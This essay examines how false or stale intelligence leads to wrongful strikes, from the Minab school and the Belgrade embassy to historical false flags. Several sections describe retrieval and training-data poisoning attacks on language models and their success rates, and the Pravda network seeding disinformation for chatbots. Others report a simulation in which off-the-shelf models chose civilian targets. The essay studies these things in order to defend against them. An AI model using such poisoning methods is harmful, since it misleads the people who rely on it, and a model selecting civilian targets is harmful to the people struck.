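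Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on a second Bloomberg investigation. To use invented figures, 30 reviewers working ten hours a day for four days would have 72 minutes of staff time per target, shared between imagery specialists, weapons planners, lawyers and everyone else. The real site passed through all of those groups, and officials said confidence in its military label stayed high throughout.

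On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. There is no final death toll. UN investigators put the number of dead at more than 150, including about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Bloomberg's second investigation put the number of children killed at 123. Hindustan Times reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

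### Who was supposed to notice

US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven didn't flag the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

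Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it wasn't designed to make. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. Such a tool might have detected the football pitch, but it could not have found the analyst's remarks unless someone had also connected it to the system that held them.

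The public accounts don't show that an AI system chose the school by itself, or that a language model handled its entry. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions on what to strike. People reviewed the target at Minab, but they started with the same wrong label as the software.

A civilian-harm team's job is to look for people and places, such as schools, that a strike could endanger. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. A full team might have found the school among 1,000 targets, but it's impossible to know.

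Central Command vetted targets before the war, according to Bloomberg. It must therefore have either skipped the school or failed to correct its label.

### Recklessness or misplaced confidence

In September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door.

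The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies striking Lamerd. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected all of it.

In the mission's view, the United States acted recklessly at Minab, not just negligently, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which reviewers were confident that the site was military. The two accounts could both be right if commanders had no doubts about this entry but knew that the database as a whole was unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office had reported the database's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. A court would have to decide whether such general knowledge is enough for recklessness.

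The two accounts also differ on why the building was hit. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there. Bloomberg's sources say nobody had updated the building's listing as a military site. Both could be right, since a report of a visiting commander would look more believable if the database already listed the building as belonging to his organisation. But the published accounts don't say where the intelligence about the commander came from or how anyone checked it.

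The Pentagon's investigation might settle this. Central Command appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it, and he submitted his findings in April. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. By October, officials planned to withhold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions meant to force its release. The report still appears to be unpublished in November 2026, so most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials who have seen or heard about the findings.

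### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. CIA staff had the arms agency's correct street address but needed its coordinates. An officer estimated them from the street numbers of other buildings, using a method that helps soldiers find their way on the ground but is far too rough for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases of protected sites still had its old address, so checking the coordinates against them revealed no problem. Satellite images showed nothing that marked the building as an embassy.

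An intelligence officer doubted the coordinates and telephoned colleagues about them, but the warning did not stop the strike. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's government found the American explanation unconvincing.

The description of the Minab target had probably been accurate once, but the building changed. In Belgrade, the CIA described the right organisation but attached the description to the wrong building. A rule that deleted old entries would have caught the Minab mistake but not the Belgrade one, because the Belgrade target was newly prepared. In each case, one person had noticed a problem but had no reliable way to delay the strike.

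An adversary would also try to create a new but false entry. In 1999 that would probably have required tampering with a secret database or fooling an intelligence officer. If an agent searches open sources, adversaries can also plant false information there, and researchers have measured how well this works.

### Planting the answer in an archive

To mislead an agent that searches an archive, an attacker needs to get a passage containing a false claim into the archive, have the agent retrieve it, and make the claim convincing enough for the model to repeat.

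Older experiments showed that this takes only a few passages. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues chose a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, then added five false passages per question to archives of up to several million texts. With one archive of about 2.7 million texts, the model gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The size of the archive offered little protection because the model receives only the few passages that best match the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, limited the attacker to one passage per question and still reported higher success rates than earlier attacks.

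These tests used general-knowledge questions that the attacker knew beforehand. In a war, an adversary can't see an analyst's exact wording, but it isn't hard to guess that someone will ask what is inside a particular warehouse. The tests also left out the staff and other intelligence that could catch a wrong answer before a strike, so they measure only how often the model's answer is wrong.

An attacker can also poison a model's training data, though this is slower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred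 documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

This experiment suggests that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker did, which would make large models much harder to poison. But today's leading models are probably far larger, and teaching a model to produce gibberish on cue is much simpler than teaching it a false claim about a building.

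In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues tested false facts more directly by replacing 0.001% of a medical model's training text with false claims about vaccines. The 2,000 fake articles they used cost about $5 to generate, and harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a buyer relying on those tests would not have detected the poisoning. The researchers caught most of the harmful answers by comparing them with a separate, structured collection of medical facts.

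False text about a particular building is probably more dangerous in the archive than in the model's training data, because a model is unlikely to remember one obscure address from training, while a retrieval system will fetch whatever the archive contains about it. The archive is also easier to fix, since staff who find the false passage can delete it without retraining the model.

### Stories published for machines to read

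An adversary can get material into an archive that collects from the open web by publishing it online, without breaking into the archive. A group of websites known as the Pravda network republishes pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US organization that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and had few human readers. The organization suggested that they might be meant for search engines and companies that gather training data, but it inferred this from how the sites work.

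In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. In a study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem. Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites in the network.

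The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard based its questions on stories the network was already pushing, and some of its prompts assumed the false claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mainly cited the network on narrow subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. They concluded that this lack of coverage explained the results better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

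Their explanation is not reassuring for target checking. Far fewer journalists write about a warehouse in a small town than about a major battle, so one false article may be most of what an agent can find about the warehouse. The BBC's Thomas Germain gave a harmless example in February 2026, when he published an invented article on his own website about how good he was at a hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude did not. No reliable source had covered the subject, so nothing contradicted his article.

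There is no public evidence that a network like Pravda has placed a false location in a military targeting system. Classified databases don't normally copy whatever appears online. But analysts use open sources, and an analyst might repeat a false story in an official summary.

### When the information is true

An agent may also pick a civilian target without anyone deceiving it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three models in charge of states in a simulated crisis and recorded which targets they chose. Drinkall ran 90 multi-turn simulations, set in three regions of the world.

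All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

| | Gemini-2.5 | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes chosen per simulation | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average civilian-harm score | 17.6 | 28.4 |

The third model was GPT-4o. Across the experiment, the average harm score rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test would not have shown this rise. The rise also suggests that staff should watch an agent more closely as a crisis goes on, when they are likely to be tired and more used to accepting its suggestions.

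These were off-the-shelf models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. The benchmark tests what kinds of target a model will choose. The failure at Minab was different, because the reviewers apparently believed they were approving a strike on a military site. A model that never chose a known school could still have recommended that one. An armed force therefore needs to test both the model's choices and the records it chooses from.

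### Using public maps as an alarm

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. In June, the Pentagon introduced an agent project that Bloomberg described as a similar effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 places that are now civilian. The software flags 16 of them, along with 49 (5%) of the 980 genuine military sites. Staff then have 65 places to examine closely instead of 1,000, which would be a large improvement even though 49 of the 65 are false alarms.

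The other four civilian sites are now in more danger, because reviewers may treat the lack of an alarm as approval. An adversary could also tamper with the public source, removing a clinic from a map or labelling a barracks as a school. Reviewers should therefore recheck any target that a map labels as civilian, but never treat a missing label as evidence that a site is military.

### The check before approval

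Staff can't investigate every building with equal care. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence set out to update several thousand old target records, and the critical ones took more than a year. Staff should start with the sites to be struck on the first day of a war, especially those close to homes or on land the military may have given up. For each site, they can work through four steps.

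1. Find the age of the evidence. The date on a file may only show when somebody last opened or copied it. Staff need to know when anyone last saw signs of military activity, and they need a recent image to compare with the old one. The image should come from a working day, since a school yard on a Friday, Iran's day of rest, would probably be empty.

2. Find out who first reported that the site was military, and open that original report. A planted claim will often be recent, so it may pass the first step easily and fail this one. If an agent wrote "local reporting indicates", the reviewer has to reach the post or message behind the phrase. A claim with no traceable origin can be a reason to collect more information, but it shouldn't support a strike by itself. Copies of it don't count as further sources.

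3. Try to show that the site is civilian. One person should study the images without being told the label and write down what the building appears to be. Another can search local maps, school and hospital lists, and analysts' remarks in systems that don't feed the main database. At Minab, either person might have found the school. In Belgrade, the images gave no clue, and someone would have had to ask a diplomat or a resident where the embassy was.

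4. Name the person who can take the target off the list, and make sure that person can be reached until the weapon can no longer be recalled or diverted. Any analyst with a specific doubt should be able to suspend the strike until that person answers. If the doubt proves right, the correction has to go into the main database, the no-strike list, allies' copies and any notes the agent has saved. Otherwise the target may reappear the next time someone asks for a list.

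An adversary could abuse the fourth step by planting signs of civilian life at a real military site. This is a reason to set a deadline for resolving each doubt and to send a drone or a second analyst to check, rather than deleting the target automatically. A missile launcher may drive away during the delay, but a building will usually still be there the next day, and staff can use the time to find out what is inside.

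## Requiring corroboration that one adversary cannot fake

An officer who doubts a claim will usually ask whether anyone else has reported the same thing, but matching reports support the claim only if they could have differed. The ships off Novorossiysk all reported the same false position, and the liaison officer's report matched the warehouse post because it was copied from it.

### What makes two sources independent

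Two sources are independent if the accident or lie that makes one wrong would not affect the other. Suppose one source wrongly calls a civilian site military. If the other source is then more likely to make the same mistake, the two are not independent. Independent sources can still agree, as when honest witnesses report a depot that is really there.

Sources can lose their independence by copying from the same original, relying on the same sensor or being processed by the same model. If one language model translates an intercepted call, describes a drone image and summarises the local press, a systematic error in that model can distort all three.

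Deception is hardest to detect when a single adversary uses several channels. An online rumour, an informant's tip and a staged radio conversation have different authors and arrive through different equipment, even when one person planned all three. Staff who trace each one back will find no copying between them.

Independence alone is also not enough. The satellite image of trucks was independent of the post, but any food warehouse has trucks, so the image hardly changed the odds.

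### Three reports about one site

In an illustrative case, 5% of the sites on a list are military, so the prior odds that a site is military are 1 to 19. A report calling a site military arrives with probability 0.8 if the site is military and 0.08 if it is not, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

One report raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10, giving 1,000 to 19, or 98%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 34%.

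Now suppose that, if the site is civilian, there is a 20% chance an adversary has planted all three reports. The probability of seeing three reports about a civilian site is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08³, or just over 0.2. For a military site it is 0.8³, or 0.512. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 2.6, and the probability that the site is military is about 12%.

More reports through the same three channels wouldn't help much. If there is a 0.2 chance that the adversary planted everything, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5, which caps the probability at about 21%. One more report of the same quality from a source the adversary could not reach would raise the probability from 12% to 57%. The original three reports could raise it to 90% only if the chance of planting were below about 1 in 400.

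Nobody can precisely measure the chance that an adversary planted the evidence, but a staff that leaves it out of the calculation is in effect assuming it is zero.

### Almost a hundred reports from one man

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Most of their information came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned it into almost 100 reports. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb described this intelligence failure in 2005.

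In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that several human sources supported the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, told The Guardian in 2011 that he had made his story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another of the sources a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his reporting.

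Satellite images, a different kind of evidence, could have exposed the human source. They showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used at one site. According to the commission, analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. That was possible, but it meant that the images could no longer count against his account. If staff treat contrary evidence as deception, they need to be equally suspicious of evidence that supports their view.

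### Heat and radar

Missile warning has a stricter tradition of corroboration, partly because its early sensors gave false alarms. In October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland mistook echoes from the rising moon for a missile attack. The radars also gave only about 15 minutes' warning, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*. The United States developed satellites that could give more warning by detecting the heat of a rocket's exhaust.

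By the early 1970s the United States had both radar and infrared satellites, which relied on different physics. The moon does not look like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite, and reflected sunlight does not follow a missile's path on radar. Warning staff call the use of both "dual phenomenology". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes its use in a 2011 US instruction, since released in redacted form and possibly superseded, for judging how serious a possible missile launch is.

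The same instruction describes a less well-known safeguard. The system sends each sensor message over both a fast link and a slower, more survivable one, and software deletes the second copy before anyone processes it. Intelligence archives would benefit from a similar filter, though reworded copies of a report are much harder to find than duplicate messages.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. UPI (2019) reported that alarms sounded at several American sites. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and an airborne command post took off. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

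The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the false alarm on a technician who put a training tape into a live computer, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* points to routine testing of an overworked system. In either case, the false attack came from inside the warning network, so alarms at several sites were not independent confirmation. The satellite data helped because the false attack had not contaminated it.

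A faulty computer chip caused another alarm in June 1980. The number of missiles on the screens jumped from 2 to 0 to 200, which made operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. An adversary faking the warning would probably have chosen more consistent numbers.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told David Hoffman of The Washington Post that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he also distrusted the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhausts. Ground radars could not have seen real missiles until some minutes later, so Petrov had to decide without them. The four later reports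 did not independently confirm the first, because all five came from the same type of sensor looking at the same reflections.

None of these alarms involved an adversary. Fooling both a heat sensor and a radar from outside would be hard without launching a rocket. An intruder in the computer that merges their data could more easily make it show a false attack, as the 1979 exercise did by accident. Staff therefore need a way to see each sensor's data before the computer combines it.

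### Keeping passages apart

An agent that searches an archive usually reads all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question from each passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the others. A program then combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps only the keywords that appear in enough of them. A false passage can therefore add only one to the count for "ammunition", however many times it repeats the word.

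This limit lets the researchers calculate the worst that any false passage could do. With ten passages, one of them malicious, they could guarantee a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions, whatever the attacker wrote. For short written answers, the figure was 26% to 38%. In tests with actual attacks, the attacker's chosen answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% in the worst cases without the defence. The defence made the system take 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. The models tested were small or are now old, but the approach should work with newer ones because the guarantee comes from how the program combines answers.

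The guarantee, however, holds only when useful, honest passages outnumber malicious ones. It fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. If only two of forty retrieved items describe what is inside a particular warehouse, the other 38 offer no protection against a lie about its contents.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobustRAG loses too much information and performs poorly when nobody is attacking. Its own system looks for answers that contradict each other, keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction, and prefers more reliable documents if two sets are the same size. The system's main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false and depends on software recognising the contradictions. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares many small combinations of passages and chooses one close to the majority.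 With a fifth of the passages poisoned, it cut the attack success rate to 1% on one dataset, with 71% accuracy.

Tan and colleagues' guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are clean, meaning they contain no false passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs, so at least 23 must be clean. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21.

All of these methods count passages separately even when they come from the same source. One false post about the warehouse may be repeated in a liaison report and yesterday's summary before the agent searches again. Three of the ten passages would then be false, which is too many for either of the last two guarantees. A military version should therefore group passages by origin before it combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues' design already allows groups, but it forms them from neighbouring search results.

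Digital signatures could help with the grouping. A sender uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a proposed protocol for carrying cryptographic proof of origin through to an agent's answer. But a message with a valid signature can still be false. A patrol with a spoofed receiver will sign its false position, just as an aircraft can send a false position in an authentic IFF reply. Residents don't sign their posts, so an agent that ignored unsigned messages could miss a resident's warning that a building is a school.

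### A vote among models

A majority vote among several models given the same evidence can be weak corroboration, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

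Such errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an answer that some model had right on about 14% of them.

Extra votes may add little when they are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula in which N votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, 15 models are worth 1.9 independent votes, and no number of models would be worth more than two.

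These tests involved no planted documents. If all 15 models read the same false report, their mistakes would probably be even more alike. A second model may still catch the first model's misreading of a report, but their agreement is little evidence that the report is true.

### Whether the reviewer counts

A human reviewer could be the second source. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

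In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the study's adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 44–45% of trials, by the researchers' measure. That probably exaggerates their distrust, because the measure counts advice as followed only if somebody switched to it. The number of trials suggests that it counts people who were already right, and had no reason to switch, as rejecting the advice.

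The cadets had two advantages that a target reviewer may lack. They wrote down their own answer before seeing the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check it by eye. This analysis excluded the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, but an officer who sees only "probable ammunition depot, high confidence" is closer to the cadets' situation in those rounds. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which the system shows a commander one "best" target after removing the alternatives. The West Point experiment also couldn't measure what happens when people fail to act because the software raises no alarm, which was part of the problem at Minab.

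Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the system's advice, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust. That helps if the advice is good, but an explanation based on a planted report may be just as convincing.

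A reviewer who studies the original evidence and records a judgement before seeing the agent's answer can reasonably count as a second check on the agent's reasoning. But a reviewer who reads the same planted report is not a second source for its claims. To corroborate them, somebody has to look at the site through another sensor or ask a person who has been there.

### A rule scaled to the harm

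Once staff have traced the reports and merged the copies, they should also merge any that share an author or a sensor. If one model interpreted several of them, a person should reread the originals. Staff should then work out how one adversary could have faked all the remaining reports. If posting online and paying an informant would have been enough, those reports count as only one source when used as corroboration.

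How much support they need should depend on what happens if they are wrong. One possible scale is:

| Action | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| Send a drone, question a patrol or move people to shelter | One report, even an anonymous one |
| Disrupt something that staff can quickly restore | Two reports with separate origins |
| Strike a site where staff expect no civilians | Two different kinds of evidence, one from a sensor the force controls |
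| Strike near civilians, or where a neutral country's forces may be | The same, plus a third source that an adversary would have to deceive separately, and a reviewer who judged the evidence before seeing the agent's answer |

A staff can also set a numerical threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If it considers a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as missing a real target, it should want odds of at least 99 to 1 that the target is real. In the earlier example, three independent reports gave odds of only about 53 to 1, or 98%, which would not be enough. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that in votes by 28 models, setting the approval threshold by how serious each kind of error was, instead of using a simple majority, reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50.

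Commanders will object, correctly, that requiring corroboration takes time and lets real targets escape. The same invented figures can be used to calculate how many. Suppose a list has 50 military sites and 950 civilian ones, and three honest, independent channels report on each.

| Reports required | Military sites approved | Civilian sites approved |
|---|---|---|
| One particular report | 40 | 76 |
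| Any two of the three | 45 | 17 |
| All three | 26 | 0.5 on average |

Requiring all three channels loses almost half of the real targets. Requiring any two does better in both columns than relying on one channel, but it still approves 17 civilian sites. An adversary could also protect a real depot by jamming one channel, which is a reason to let staff substitute another source of equal quality instead of requiring a fixed list of sources.

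The objection is strongest for mobile missiles, which may fire or drive away before a second sensor can check the report. Under American doctrine, as Hayes describes it, commanders accept more false alarms about shorter-range missiles in return for speed, while warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be unambiguous. Accepting more false alarms makes sense when a false warning may only send troops to a shelter for twenty minutes, but it doesn't justify firing at the supposed launch site on the same evidence. If a launcher is about to fire and only one report places it beside a clinic, a commander can sound the alarm and ready the missile defences at once, while a drone checks the location.

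## Recognising a staged provocation

Different kinds of evidence can agree because somebody staged the scene they all record. A government that stages an attack on itself to blame someone else, which historians call a false flag, can supply a body, a recording and eyewitnesses at once. Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union each used a false flag before invading a neighbour in the 1930s. Confessions and archives have since revealed much of what they did, so we can now check which clues outsiders could have used at the time.

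### Mukden, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, a small explosion damaged the Japanese-owned South Manchurian Railway near Mukden (now Shenyang) in north-east China. Officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway, had set it off. They blamed Chinese soldiers and seized the city, and within about five months Japan had occupied Manchuria.

The explosion was real, but the officers lied about who had caused it. They had to convince the Japanese public, foreign governments and, unusually, their own government in Tokyo. Some clues were visible immediately. The damage was so slight that a train from Changchun still reached Mukden on time. The Chinese forces also didn't behave like an army that had just started a fight. According to Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*, their commander, Zhang Xueliang, had been a guest at the British legation in Beijing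 that evening. When he heard that the Japanese had taken Mukden and killed at least 80 of his soldiers, he ordered his troops to return their weapons to the depot and not retaliate.

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, sent a five-member commission under the Earl of Lytton. It reported a year later that Japan's operations that night were not "legitimate self-defense", as quoted in Time's *Five Wise Westerners*. The commission did not rule out that officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves, according to *Manchurian Dispute*, a 1932 newspaper summary. The League refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, and Japan left the League in 1935, according to the Library of Congress. The plot became known after the Second World War, and one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, published his own account in 1956.

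### Gleiwitz, 1939

Germany staged a series of border incidents just before it invaded Poland. The best known took place on 31 August 1939 at a radio station in Gleiwitz, then a German town. Alfred Naujocks, an SS officer, described it in a 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trials, which the history site PHDN reproduces. Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, had told him that the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. Naujocks and his men seized the station, broadcast a speech in Polish for three or four minutes, fired some pistol shots and left.

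They also left a man at the entrance, unconscious and with blood on his face. He was Franciszek Honiok, a farmer known for his Polish sympathies, whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before and then murdered for the operation. At a customs post, the SS left six concentration camp prisoners whom they had dressed in Polish uniforms and shot, according to HistoryNet. Gleiwitz was the only site where the plan required the attackers to announce what they were doing. The broadcast let people who had seen nothing hear a confession from the supposed attackers.

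German officials brought American correspondents to the scene the next day but let no neutral party investigate in detail. *Hitler's Declaration of War (September 1, 1939)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how Hitler presented the invasion to Germans as self-defence. He cited border incidents in his speech but did not name Gleiwitz. Britain and France were not persuaded and declared war on Germany on 3 September.

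The details became public at Nuremberg six years later. Many still depend on Naujocks's word, although another witness, Erwin von Lahousen, testified that German military intelligence had been told to provide Polish uniforms.

### Mainila, 1939

On 26 November 1939, Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accused Finland of shelling Soviet troops near the border village of Mainila. *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (Molotov, 1939) claimed that seven shots from Finland had killed four soldiers and wounded nine, and demanded that Finland pull its troops back 20 to 25 kilometres.

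Finland replied the next day with unusually precise evidence. *Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow* (Yrjö-Koskinen, 1939) reported that Finnish border guards had logged the shots as they happened. The shells had landed near the village, no more than 800 metres from the border, and the sound suggested a gun 1.5 to 2 kilometres further south-east, deeper in Soviet territory. Marshal Mannerheim, who chaired Finland's defence council, said his nearest light battery was 20 kilometres from the border, according to a footnote in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the US embassy in Moscow.

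Yrjö-Koskinen suggested that the Soviet army might have had an accident during firing practice, which gave Moscow an easy way to back down. He also proposed a joint inquiry under a 1928 agreement. In his answer, Molotov rejected the idea of an accident, did not mention the inquiry and renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty. Soviet forces invaded on 30 November.

At least one experienced observer misread the Soviet note. Two days before the invasion, the Gisborne Herald's *Soviet Accusing Finland* (1939) reported that a New York Times correspondent in Moscow thought the note seemed moderate. He believed it showed that the Soviets did not intend to attack, provided that Finland could explain the shots as an accident. He was judging the accusation by its tone, which the Soviet government could choose freely.

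The staging convinced few people abroad. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Northern Europe* described almost unanimous condemnation of the invasion, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December. Proof from the Soviet side came decades later, when the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar examined the daily reports of Soviet troops in the area and found no losses for the period.

### The attack that nobody staged

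A false provocation can also arise by mistake. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack and fired for hours at radar and sonar contacts in bad weather. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, then cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action.

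President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway. His administration treated intercepted North Vietnamese messages as proof of the attack, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force, with only two senators voting against. The National Security Agency had handled the intercepts. In a study released in 2005, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, concluded that there had been no second attack. Staff had mistranslated or misread messages, some of which concerned the boats damaged on 2 August. The agency then gave officials only the intercepts that suggested an attack had happened. Hanyok thought its staff were covering up their mistakes.

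An analyst looking for staging would have correctly found none here. There were no planted bodies or wreckage, and the Maddox's crew had seen no enemy boats that night. Ruling out staging therefore doesn't establish that an attack happened.

### Ukraine, 2022

In early 2022, the United States tried to expose Russian pretexts before Russia could use them. On 14 January, officials said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces in eastern Ukraine. On 3 February, they described a planned propaganda film with explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. Reporters asked for proof, but the State Department would not release any.

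That film never appeared in public. Russia may have dropped it because of the disclosure, but the intelligence may also have been wrong, or the film may have been one of many ideas that nobody had approved.

Cruder productions did appear. On 18 February, Denis Pushilin and Leonid Pasechnik, who led the two Russian-backed separatist regions, published videos ordering civilians to evacuate because Ukraine was about to attack. Pushilin gave that day's date in his video. Journalists checked the files' metadata, the stored information about when and how a file was made, and found that both videos dated from 16 February. Another video supposedly showed saboteurs attacking a chlorine store on 18 February. Its metadata gave a creation date of 8 February and listed a 2010 clip of explosions at a Finnish firing range.

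A few days later, separatist media showed bodies from an alleged roadside bombing. Forensic specialists told Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, that one skull had a cut consistent with an autopsy. If the cut did come from an autopsy, the man's body had probably been in a mortuary before the supposed attack.

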